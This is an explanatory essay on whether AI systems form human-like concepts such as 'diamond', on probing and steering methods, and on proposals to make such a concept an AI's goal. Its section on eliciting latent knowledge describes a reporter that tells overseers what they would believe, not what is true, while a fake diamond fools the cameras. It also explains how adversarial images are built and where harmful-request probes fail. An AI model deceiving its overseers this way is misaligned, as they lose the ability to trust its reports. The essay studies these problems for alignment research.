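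Mahner and colleagues predicted human odd-one-out choices using only half of each network's dimensions at a time. The predictions were right 42% of the time with the half more widely shared among networks, and 37% with the other half. The more widely shared dimensions are therefore closer to human concepts, but 42% is still only about a quarter of the way from guessing to the best possible score. The less shared dimensions contributed just as much to each network's measure of how similar objects are, and people can't name much of what these networks use to compare objects.

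### Good boundaries, odd neighbourhoods

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) sorted the trios by the kind of difficulty they posed. Some contained three very different things, others three things from one category, and others tested the boundary of a category, as two diamonds and a pearl would.

| Kind of trio | Image networks | Agreement among people |
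|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 36–57% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–63% | 66% |
| Boundary of a category | 70–94% | 89% |

A network can beat the last column because its score counts matches with the majority's answer, and individual people often disagree with the majority.

The networks were much better at telling categories apart than at placing them in broad groups. One network placed lizards close to plants and fruit, apparently because of similar textures, colours and backgrounds. Similarly, a network might reliably separate diamonds from pearls but group diamonds with ice cubes instead of with other minerals. This would matter little if the network only had to recognise diamonds, but more if it had to predict how to treat an unfamiliar stone, because such predictions depend on which things it represents as similar.

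Muttenthaler and colleagues then trained a network to imitate the THINGS judgments and used it to teach the others. Agreement on very different things rose to between 66% and 69%. The retrained networks also did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning a new category from a single labelled example. This supports natural abstractions, since it suggests that human groupings are useful and not just a habit. But people also chose the categories in those tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning which things people tend to group together.

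### Gemstones, rocks and shiny surfaces

Diamond is a material, but THINGS consists mostly of things like chairs and aardvarks. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, Schmidt, Hebart and colleagues (2025) instead used 600 photographs of 200 materials, found by searching the web. They asked 5,038 people which of two materials was more like a third, and got 1.87 million answers. Thirty-six dimensions explained most of the similarities, including "mineral", "metallic", "viscous" and "gemstone".

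A photograph of jade scored high on "mineral", "green" and "gemstone". Pieces of nephrite and jadeite of the same green would presumably score nearly the same, as would a diamond and a good piece of moissanite. The dimensions describe what people can see or guess from a picture, so an AI could match all 36 perfectly without having the chemist's concept of diamond.

Schmidt and colleagues could predict an image's place on these dimensions from the activations of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. For 48 new images, the predicted similarities had a correlation of 0.79 with people's similarity judgments. CLIP's activations clearly contain the information, but the researchers used human judgments to weight them, so CLIP may group materials differently without that weighting. Similarities between the names of the materials, calculated from how people use the words, explained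 only 11% of the variation in people's judgments, so the names evidently leave out most of what people notice in the photographs.

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had several multimodal models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They turned the ratings into a map with eight dimensions, in which similar rocks are close together, and rotated and stretched it to fit the human one. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the correlation with people was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for hue (how red or green a rock was). In a map with ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, so the model's ratings did reflect hue, but too weakly for it to show up in the first eight dimensions. An older image classifier, ResNet-50, had a correlation of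 0.01 for hue.

GPT-4o's map also predicted how people classify rocks better than the map made from people's own ratings, explaining 89.5% of the variation compared with 83.5%. Sanders and colleagues think the model's ratings were less noisy, since most pairs had only one or two human ratings. Adding five dimensions almost eliminated the difference.

These studies all measure similarity. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested something closer to identification, which is whether people and models can recognise the same material under a different light or in a different shape. It compared 420 people with 12 multimodal models on computer-generated images of single objects. In the simplest task, people picked the matching material 80% of the time and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, 77%. The model did slightly better than people when the lighting changed (80% against 77%),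 but worse when the shape changed (74% against 83%). It also tended to do worse on the problems that people found hard.

A different task exposed a large gap, despite this apparent agreement. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues showed people and Qwen pairs of objects with different surfaces, and asked whether the material was the same, which object was glossier and which was more metallic. Even when their answers identified a difference in both gloss and metallic look, people called the material the same 14% of the time, and Qwen did so 40% of the time. An AI guard might likewise detect that the stone in the case has become duller since yesterday and still report that it's the same diamond.

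### Did the machines just copy us?

Nearly all these systems learned from photographs that people took, labels that people chose or text that people wrote. A photographer puts the ring in the middle of the picture, and a caption writer mentions the diamond but not the dust on it. A system trained on such data could learn human concepts from these choices, even if nothing about the physical world would lead it to them.

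*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people's judgments of similarity follow the same pattern for pictures and for language, and that models based on language models account for this pattern best. This may be because language records how the world is organised, or language models may be good at predicting people because they were trained on so much of what people write.

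Labels and captions can't be the whole explanation, though. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested how well networks agreed with people about very different things. Before any retraining, the best was DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels or captions, and the worst was a classifier trained on human labels. But human categories still influenced DINOv2's training, because its 142 million pictures include a collection that people put together to illustrate thousands of nouns.

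Mahner and colleagues found better evidence in monkeys. They used the networks' dimensions to predict the activity of neurons in a visual area of two macaques' brains. Networks with more widely shared dimensions predicted the activity better (a correlation of 0.74), and the shared dimensions predicted it better than the others did. Macaques don't learn from captions or the web, and although their kinship with us can explain why their brains resemble ours, it doesn't explain why the networks' dimensions match their neurons. However, the test used photographs of objects that people care about, so the match might not hold for other pictures, such as random close-ups of a forest floor.

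The choice of training pictures makes some difference. In a comparison of four networks that differed only in their training data, the dimensions of the one trained only on faces were about half as widely shared as those of the networks trained on varied objects. But seven versions of CLIP trained on different collections from the web were unusually alike. Variety therefore seems to matter more than the particular collection, although all these collections came from people.

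### Learners without language

A learner can get some physical concepts from text but not others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models without access to the senses fell short on the features that depend on sensing and moving. Video models, by contrast, can learn from visual input but have no words for what it shows.

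In 2025 a team at Meta led by Quentin Garrido tested V-JEPA, a network trained to predict hidden parts of videos, with a method psychologists use on infants. An infant who sees a toy vanish behind a screen tends to look longer if the screen lifts and the toy is gone. The researchers showed V-JEPA matched pairs of possible and impossible clips and measured surprise as the gap between what the network predicted and what came next. On one standard set, the gap was larger for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs. A version trained on only about a week of video still did better than chance.

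V-JEPA had therefore learned, without labels or text, something like object permanence, the idea that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. It did much worse on solidity, the rule that one object can't pass through another. The shared-data problem remains because people filmed the videos, but hidden objects continue to exist regardless of who is filming.

The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits had even less human influence in its data, which contained no pictures or words. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly but did not recover Newton's law of force. The contrast with V-JEPA makes sense if learners form a concept when their predictions depend on it. Keeping track of hidden objects makes almost any video easier to predict, whereas a planet's next position can be predicted from the shape of its orbit, without using forces. By the same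 logic, a video model would probably learn that diamonds are small, hard things that glitter and stay where people put them, but it would be unlikely to learn that they are made of carbon, because that would rarely help it predict a video.

### Geometry in children, adults and networks

Some psychologists believe that children are born with basic geometric concepts. In *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2025) tested the alternative, that enough visual experience is all it takes to learn them. They used 43 puzzles, each with five images that illustrate a concept, such as parallel lines or a shape with a hole, and one that doesn't. They compared each network's activations for the six images and counted the image least similar to the others as the network's choice.

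| Group | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 17% |
| ALIGN (pictures and captions) | 24% |
| American children aged 3 to 6 | 38% |
| CLIP, the better of two versions (pictures and captions) | 38% |
| ResNet-18 (pictures and labels) | 40% |
| DINOv2 (pictures only) | 49% |
| Mundurucu adults and children | 65% |
| American adults | 85% |

The Mundurucu are an Amazonian people, and those who took part had little or no schooling. They and the Americans found roughly the same kinds of puzzle hard, which suggests that these concepts don't depend much on culture. DINOv2 and another network of similar design also did well and badly on much the same kinds of puzzle as the young children, with correlations above 0.90. But those correlations rest on only seven groups of puzzles. The symmetry group contained just three puzzles, and no network got more than a third of them right.

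Training with captions didn't help here. ALIGN did worst, though it had learned from 700 million captioned pictures, far more than any of the networks trained without captions. Captions rarely mention that two lines are parallel, so that information may do little to help a network match pictures with captions. The networks trained on the most human language were the least like people, which is some evidence against the copying explanation, at least for geometry.

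Human and machine concepts may also have a similar shape. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts are convex regions in a space of qualities, which means that anything between two members of a concept is also a member. If a colourless stone and a deep yellow one are both diamonds, a pale yellow stone between them should be a diamond too. Lenka Tetkova and colleagues looked for such regions inside neural networks (described in Jensen, 2025).

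They tested whether concepts were convex in two ways. The first test checks whether every point on a straight line between two members of a concept also belongs to it. The second allows for curved arrangements by linking each item to similar ones and checking whether the shortest path between two members through these links stays within the concept. They found a good deal of convexity in networks for images, text, sound, human movement and medical data. Further training on a specific task increased it, and networks whose concepts were more convex beforehand tended to learn the task better.

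The increase after training is partly a result of how classifiers are designed. A typical classifier ends by calculating a weighted sum for each category and choosing the largest, which always divides the last layer into convex regions. Convexity before that training is more interesting, because the network had not yet been trained on the category labels. It would help explain how people and networks can both learn a category from a few examples. But two convex concepts can have different boundaries. For example, "diamond" and "diamond or moissanite" might each form a perfectly convex region.

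### Pictures made to break the agreement

None of the comparisons so far used pictures designed to make people and networks disagree. Adversarial images are pictures altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, like the picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon. To make that picture, an attacker calculates how each number in the original affects the network's score for "gibbon", then changes each number slightly in the direction that raises the score.

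Tiny changes are enough because there are so many of them. A small colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1 and affects the score with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, though a person would hardly see the difference. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the score by only about 0.04. This is why a network can handle a grainy photograph but fail on one that looks clean. Testing on more ordinary photographs won't reveal the problem, because the harmful combination of changes almost never occurs by chance.

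In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to fix this by changing the network's design. Their network receives the same picture at several resolutions and combines the answers. A pattern of faint dots that works at full resolution tends to blur away in the smaller copies, so an attacker has to find a change that works at every scale. The changes that did fool the network often made sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white parts as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes.

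Other researchers soon showed that the network was far easier to fool than it had seemed. The way it combined its answers, together with some randomness in the design, had made it hard for the usual attack programs to find the best changes, and stronger attacks succeeded much more often. This also casts some doubt on the evidence from the spiky elephant, because an attack program that can't find subtle changes may make obvious ones instead. Sensible-looking errors therefore don't prove that the network has a sensible concept of elephants.

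The results still fit the convergent abstraction hypothesis better than the stronger one, because a learner's design seems to affect the boundaries of its concepts. Mahner and colleagues found no clear effect of design when they compared convolutional networks, transformers and other designs trained on the same photographs. But they used ordinary photographs, for which most designs have learned to give similar answers. Design may matter mainly for images unlike any real photograph.

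## How could watching what activates reveal an AI's concept of diamond?

To look for a concept of diamond, researchers usually show a network examples with and without diamonds and see which activations differ. For a household robot, the steps would be:

1. Collect video clips and label each one according to whether it contains a diamond.
2. Run the clips through the network and record the activations at one layer.
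3. Use the labels to find a direction that separates the two groups of activations.
4. Test that direction on clips that played no part in finding it.
5. Amplify or remove the direction inside the network and check whether the robot's behaviour changes as expected.

If a direction passes the fourth step, the activations contain information related to the label. Only the fifth step tests whether the network uses that information.

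Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared several ways of finding the direction. One of the simplest is difference of means:

w = (average h for clips with a diamond) − (average h for clips without one)

Here h is the list of activations for a clip. A new clip's score is w·h (multiply entry by entry, then add).

Another option is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns the weights w and an offset b from the labelled clips. It turns the score into a probability:

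P(diamond) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to lower a penalty, which for each clip is −ln of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. If w·h + b is 2, the probability of diamond is 88%. The penalty is then 0.13 if the clip contains a diamond and 2.13 if it doesn't, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes.

A few hundred examples are often enough to train a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used 450 prompts to train probes to detect harmful requests, on layers with 3,584 to 5,120 numbers.

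### Right answers for the wrong reason

Suppose a layer has only three numbers. The first responds to diamonds, the second to the spoken word "diamond" and the third to sparkle, but the researchers don't know this. They start with four clips:

- two jewellery adverts, with activations (1, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 2)
- a card game in which someone says "two of diamonds", with activations (0, 2, 0)
- a cooking video, with activations (0, 0, 0)

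The averages are (1, 3, 2) for the adverts and (0, 1, 0) for the other clips, so difference of means gives w = (1, 2, 2). The adverts score 13 and 9, and the others score 4 and 0. A cut-off of 6.5, halfway between the two average scores, sorts all four clips correctly. A linear probe trained for long enough on the same clips ends up with weights proportional to (1, 0, 2). With those weights, both adverts score 5 and both other clips score 0, so a cut-off of 2.5 also sorts them correctly.

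Three new clips show that neither direction represents diamond:

| New clip | Activations | Difference of means | Linear probe | Either method with a contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull, uncut diamond, with nobody speaking | (1, 0, 0) | 1: no diamond | 1: no diamond | 1: diamond |
| An advert that passes off moissanite as diamond | (0, 3, 2) | 10: diamond | 4: diamond | 0: no diamond |
| A commentator talking about a baseball diamond | (0, 4, 0) | 8: diamond | 0: no diamond | 0: no diamond |

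A contrast set is a set of matched examples that differ in the concept we want but not in what usually appears with it. One pair of silent clips could show a diamond ring and a moissanite ring, with activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 2). In another pair, a geologist says "diamond" while holding up a rough diamond in one clip and a piece of quartz in the other, which gives (1, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 0). The average is now (1, 1.5, 1) for the diamond clips and (0, 1.5, 1) for the others. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels out the word and the sparkle, leaving w = (1, 0, 0), and a cut-off of 0.5 sorts the new clips correctly.

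Real networks seldom represent each property with a single number, but the same arithmetic works for directions in the activations. A bigger assumption is that the network distinguishes diamond from moissanite. If both stones produced the same activations, no contrast set could separate them, though trying would reveal the problem.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the changes in activations between paired examples are enough to identify the directions for the concepts that differ, even when several concepts change at once.

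### A diamond, or someone talking about one?

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes raised a similar worry about one of his own proposals. As a first step towards making a concept such as "human flourishing" an AI's goal, he suggested letting the AI watch videos and noting which neurons are active when someone says the concept's name. But those neurons might represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. Byrnes therefore proposed also checking when the neurons are active and what they connect to.

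To separate diamonds from the spoken word "diamond", researchers can include clips that show a diamond while nobody mentions it, and clips in which people talk about diamonds with none in view. Separating diamonds from pictures of diamonds is harder, because every clip is itself a picture. No collection of clips can distinguish "diamond" from "diamond on a screen", so at some point the robot has to look at a real stone. Researchers could then compare what activates when it sees a diamond on a table with what activates when it sees a life-size photograph of one in the same place. Byrnes thought that an AI might need some training in a robot body to learn that the real world is real and videos aren't.

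Turner had a similar idea for an AI that learns from rewards. If the diamond is always the only object in the room, the AI could learn to approach any object. Replacing the diamond with other objects, and not rewarding the AI for approaching them, would make that habit less useful.

In text, a probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, in which researchers give each word a random label and retrain the probe. If the probe scores nearly as well on the random labels, its original score is weak evidence that it detected the concept.

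Tsatsos used an existing contrast set for harmful requests. It pairs prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so the alarming words appear in both harmless and harmful prompts. He measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text, so they were detecting something beyond the vocabulary.

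On prompts from other collections, this advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting how a request sounds. A diamond probe could similarly pass one carefully made contrast set and still respond to something that only looks like a diamond.

### Does the network use what the probe finds?

A network that estimates the price of jewellery may carry information about the colour of the seller's shirt without using it. A probe for shirt colour could then be very accurate, and a probe for diamond could likewise be accurate without the network using what the probe detects. Barez and colleagues add that a sufficiently complex probe can score well by fitting noise, even if the activations contain no information about the concept.

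To test whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the activations and let the rest of the network run. They can amplify the direction by adding some multiple of it, or remove it completely. For a direction w of length 1, the formulas are:

Amplify: h′ = h + αw

Remove: h′ = h − (w·h)w

The diamond ring from the first example had activations (2, 0, 1) and scored 2.2 on the suspected diamond direction, (0.8, 0, 0.6). Removing that direction leaves (0.24, 0, −0.32), which scores 0. If the network relies on this direction, it should stop predicting that the stone will scratch glass but still predict that the ring will stay in the drawer. If the drawer prediction also fails, the change has damaged more than the concept of diamond. If neither prediction changes, either the network doesn't use the direction or it has another copy of the information elsewhere.

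Removing a concept that a probe can detect often doesn't change a network's output. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which probes accurately detected concepts that were irrelevant to a network's task, and others in which erasing a property left the network's predictions unchanged. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from one part of the activations with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that part didn't change the networks' answers.

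The layer also matters. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B, so its accuracy alone gave no reason to choose one layer over another. But interventions had by far their clearest effect at layer 5.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that detects whether a language model represents a statement as true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how much a small change in each one would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

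Removing features that ranked near the top of both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. So the probe's direction included features that the model used, but they were a minority.

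In one test, removing the features from a model instructed to lie changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and didn't make the model more honest. Similarly, removing a candidate direction for diamond might make a robot say "no diamond" more often, whatever is in front of it. That would show that the direction affects the robot's answers, but it would be weak evidence that the direction represents diamond.

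### How well do the methods work?

Wu and colleagues tested methods for detecting and controlling 500 concepts in two small language models from 2024, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept. The detection test included passages that used a related word in a different sense, such as "diamond" in baseball. To test control, or steering, the researchers added the concept's direction to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept, and a low rating on any of these made the overall score low.

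| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting (asking a language model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

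The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. This makes sense because training gives a probe whatever weights best separate the examples, including weights that only cancel out noise, so its direction may not be the one in which the network stores the concept. Steering with difference of means worked better, but still far worse than asking the model to mention the concept.

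A classifier that only counted words came within 0.03 of the best detection score. Language models had written most of the test passages, and passages about a concept evidently tended to use its vocabulary. So the test can't show whether the directions represent the things themselves or the words that usually go with them.

Sparse autoencoders did worst when the researchers relied on existing descriptions of the features, which a language model had written automatically. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, by minimising:

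‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the original list of activations and x̂ is the rebuilt one. The first part of the formula penalises differences between them, and the second penalises using many features at once. The formula doesn't reward features for matching human concepts, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. When Wu and colleagues chose features using the labelled examples instead of the descriptions, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Many of the dictionaries therefore contained a useful feature, but the descriptions pointed to the wrong one. Choosing features with the labelled examples didn't improve steering.

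Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this verdict. They labelled features with the tags people had put on their own forum posts, such as "baseball", and adjusted the steering strength for each feature separately. For several of the forums, the features then steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining that had scored about 0.6 in the original test, though prompting still worked better. This is good evidence that some features stand for the topics on their labels. But the researchers kept only the best matches between features and tags, so someone looking for a particular concept, such as diamond, may not find it.

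Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder features than on the original activations. They collected 113 detection tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. When a selection procedure could choose among all the methods, it picked a probe built on sparse autoencoder features for 14 tasks, and overall accuracy fell slightly. These probes were no more help when examples were scarce, when one group was much larger than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

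People can inspect the features these probes use. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one that apparently responded to equipment for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for mentions of living rooms raised the probe's AUC on altered text by 0.024. The mistake would have been harder to spot with an ordinary probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without sparse autoencoders could provide many of the same insights.

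### When the examples change

Probes often perform worse on examples unlike those they were trained on. Early probes for truth failed on sentences containing "not", according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), perhaps because they had detected something that only correlated with truth in the training data. A diamond probe might similarly respond to "there is no diamond in the box". In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that graded language learners' writing lost 37.9% of their performance on collections they hadn't been trained on, apparently because they had relied on clues such as the topic.

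Sparse autoencoders haven't fixed this. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight tasks where they changed the kind of text, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also do poorly on very long inputs and conversations with many turns.

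The network may still have the concept in these cases. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for whether a model's answer is correct could still do well if researchers trained them on the new kind of example. The activations still contained the information, but encoded it differently. So if a probe fails on unfamiliar stones, the researchers might only need new labels to train it on, though these are hard to get if they can't tell which stones are real diamonds.

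Some probes are more robust. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied probes that detect when a language model has mixed up which obligation belongs to whom. Across six models, the probes detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, and they kept an average advantage of 0.10 when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting information. Tsatsos found that probes can also keep working after developers train a model further. The direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the old probes' AUC never fell by more than 0.015.

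### What is true, or what a person would believe?

People supply the labels for all these methods, and those labels can be wrong when people can't see what happened. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates the machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each plan, and the AI carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to people. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake will look as good on camera as one that keeps it safe.

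The predictor presumably had to work out that the diamond would be gone in order to predict the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple cases where they were sure of the answer and hope it also answered honestly in harder ones.

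At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and translates it into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and answers with that. In the simple cases, people believe the truth, so the two reporters agree. If a thief tampers with the camera and takes the diamond, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

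Mistakes in the labels make training more likely to produce the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 clips and mistake a good fake for a diamond in 100 of them. A reporter that detects real diamonds will match 9,900 of the labels, while one that detects "what people label diamond" will match all 10,000, so training will select the second.

Wentworth raised a related objection to Turner's plan for training an AI to value diamonds. Turner had argued that the AI would already have a concept of diamond before it received any rewards, so it would have little reason to learn about the labelling process. Wentworth replied that the AI wouldn't need to model the whole process. If the labellers made one simple, predictable kind of mistake, such as accepting any bright, colourless stone, the AI could learn that pattern instead. Random mistakes would be much less of a problem because they have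 no pattern to learn.

A model trained on a great deal of human writing may well represent what an onlooker would believe. If it does, "diamond" and "people think it's a diamond" would be two directions in the same layer, and a linear probe could find either one, even though the probe is far too simple to simulate a person itself. A contrast set could separate the two only if it included fakes that fooled onlookers but not the person who wrote the labels.

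Christiano and colleagues suggest something like this, with a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to deceive other people and then labels what really happened. These labels rule out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that works out what the best-informed human could conclude. That second reporter would miss any trick that depends on physics nobody knows.

They also consider favouring simpler reporters. A human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator only needs to find the diamond in the predictor's model. But the translation could be very long. If the predictor represented only fields and particles, a description of where the diamond is could be more complicated than a model of a person.

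Natural abstractions would help most here. If capable predictors tend to store something close to our concept of diamond in an easily readable form, the direct translator will usually be the simpler reporter. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this because they want a method that works even in the worst case.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describes rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A direct translator gives different answers for two situations that look identical on camera, while a human simulator gives the same answer for both. But a reporter could also earn this reward by adding randomness to its answers, without being more honest.

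### Can a finite set of labels settle what diamond means?

A group of alignment researchers responded to *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an argument about what an automatic solution would imply. Suppose a method takes a set of easy cases that people have labelled and produces a reporter that meets two requirements:

- It never says "yes, the diamond is in the vault" when the true answer is no, though it may wrongly say no.
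- It correctly says yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

The new case must have the right label, so people can add it to the easy set and run the method again. If the method can always find another case, repeating it will eventually extend the concept to every case, however strange. The researchers found this suspicious because people adjust their concepts to fit their purposes when they meet something new. Extending a concept correctly therefore seems to require knowing what people care about, but the original labels only described where a diamond was. The researchers didn't manage to turn this into a proof that automatic identification is impossible.

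One of them gave the example of surgery that turns a dog into its mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its mirror-image body couldn't digest any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm, and its crystal lattice is identical to its mirror image. Someone who knew only the geometry would have no reason to treat the dog and the diamond differently.

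Commenters replied that a reporter doesn't need an answer for everything. If a machine grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault, the reporter can say that the question is ambiguous, and the AI can choose a plan that leaves the diamond whole. Many important cases aren't ambiguous. When a thief swaps the diamond for a fake behind a screen, everyone who knows the facts agrees on what happened, so the only difficulty is finding out the facts. The researchers answered that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of human values.

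The commenters have the stronger argument about diamond, since an AI that refuses to answer anything unusual could still guard one. The bigger obstacle is the first requirement, that the reporter never wrongly says yes. Labels alone can't guarantee this, because a human simulator can match every label in the easy set. Repeating the method without that guarantee could make things worse, since a fake diamond that the reporter accepted in the first round would become a training example in the second.

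## Could a concept found inside an AI be made its goal?

Even if researchers find an AI's concept of diamond and confirm that it stands for the stone, not the word or the sparkle, the AI may not have diamonds as a goal. To give it that goal, they need a pointer, which is whatever picks out one internal concept as what a goal is about. Byrnes would edit the AI's values directly, Wentworth would redirect its planning, and Turner would use rewards to attach a goal to the concept.

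### Editing what an AI values

Byrnes's 2023 proposal is for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, with learning algorithms like the brain's. The AI would have a world model that produces thoughts and a value function that rates how appealing each thought is. If a thought is a plan and its rating is high enough, the AI carries it out.

In his analogy, someone who has never cared much about the moon hears the person they most admire say that it is wonderful. From then on, everything to do with the moon seems appealing. They like the idea of moon trading cards and of going to the moon, and hate the idea of a villain blowing it up. The main change is in how much they value the concept of the moon, not in what they believe about it.

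In Byrnes's version, developers would make the same change by hand. They would let the AI learn about the world, find which activations correspond to the chosen concept, and edit the value function to give those activations a very high value. They might also set the value of everything else to zero. He used "human flourishing" as his example, but the steps would be the same for diamond.

He assumes that the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts:

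V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is the value of one concept in the thought, and each w is that concept's share of the thought. Suppose diamond has a value of 10 and every other concept has a value of 0. If "lock the diamond in the safe" is half about the diamond, it scores 5. "Recharge my battery" scores 0, but "recharge my battery so that I can keep guarding the diamond" scores 2 if a fifth of it is about the diamond. So the AI could still do chores if it thinks of them as steps towards its goal.

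The simple formula would wrongly give "smash the diamond" a 5 too, because the diamond makes up about half of that thought. Byrnes suggests that a thought in which the moon is first there and then gone gets a negative value instead. He hasn't settled the details, and anyone who wanted the AI to guard a diamond would need to.

### Giving an existing planner a new target

Wentworth's version, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so the AI has a concept close to the one people want. It also assumes that the AI has learned a general search process, which can look for a way to achieve almost any goal it is given. Developers would locate the concept and the search process, then make the concept the search's goal. This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that training gives an AI a different goal from the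 one its developers rewarded.

Wentworth thought developers might have to write the target as a combination of several internal concepts. They might also need to reset it repeatedly during training, so that a half-formed search process didn't pursue something else in the meantime. He didn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since even a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

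Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that AI systems would contain a search process that developers could redirect so easily. An AI that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, though it might compare ten, or a million. Most of the work would therefore go into coming up with good candidates, and the shortcuts it used for that might suit only its old goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that relies on shortcuts for judging which side is winning. If someone changed its goal from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would be little help, and its stored table of endgames would be useless.

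Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings and not on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance helps whatever the destination. He also pointed out that people can turn their planning to almost any task. Over a couple of years, for example, one man's job had included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books to other countries by Christmas. Shah eventually agreed that an AI could work this way, but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

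Both could be right about different diamond tasks. A robot that had learned to guard gold could probably guard diamonds using the same maps and knowledge of locks. It would be much worse at making diamonds, because guarding gold would have taught it few useful shortcuts for that.

### Rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds

Turner's 2022 plan starts with a network that has learned about the world by prediction and learned to move by imitating people. Its training data include many examples of diamonds, so it presumably has a concept of them. Developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that aren't diamonds.

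After each batch of attempts, training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. The network already represents whether a diamond is nearby, so the easiest improvement is probably something like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it". Turner calls such a learned influence a shard. The tasks then get harder and include mazes and chess games that each end near a diamond. The AI keeps forming new concepts, but training keeps reinforcing its original diamond concept and so is unlikely to replace it. The developers also offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average.

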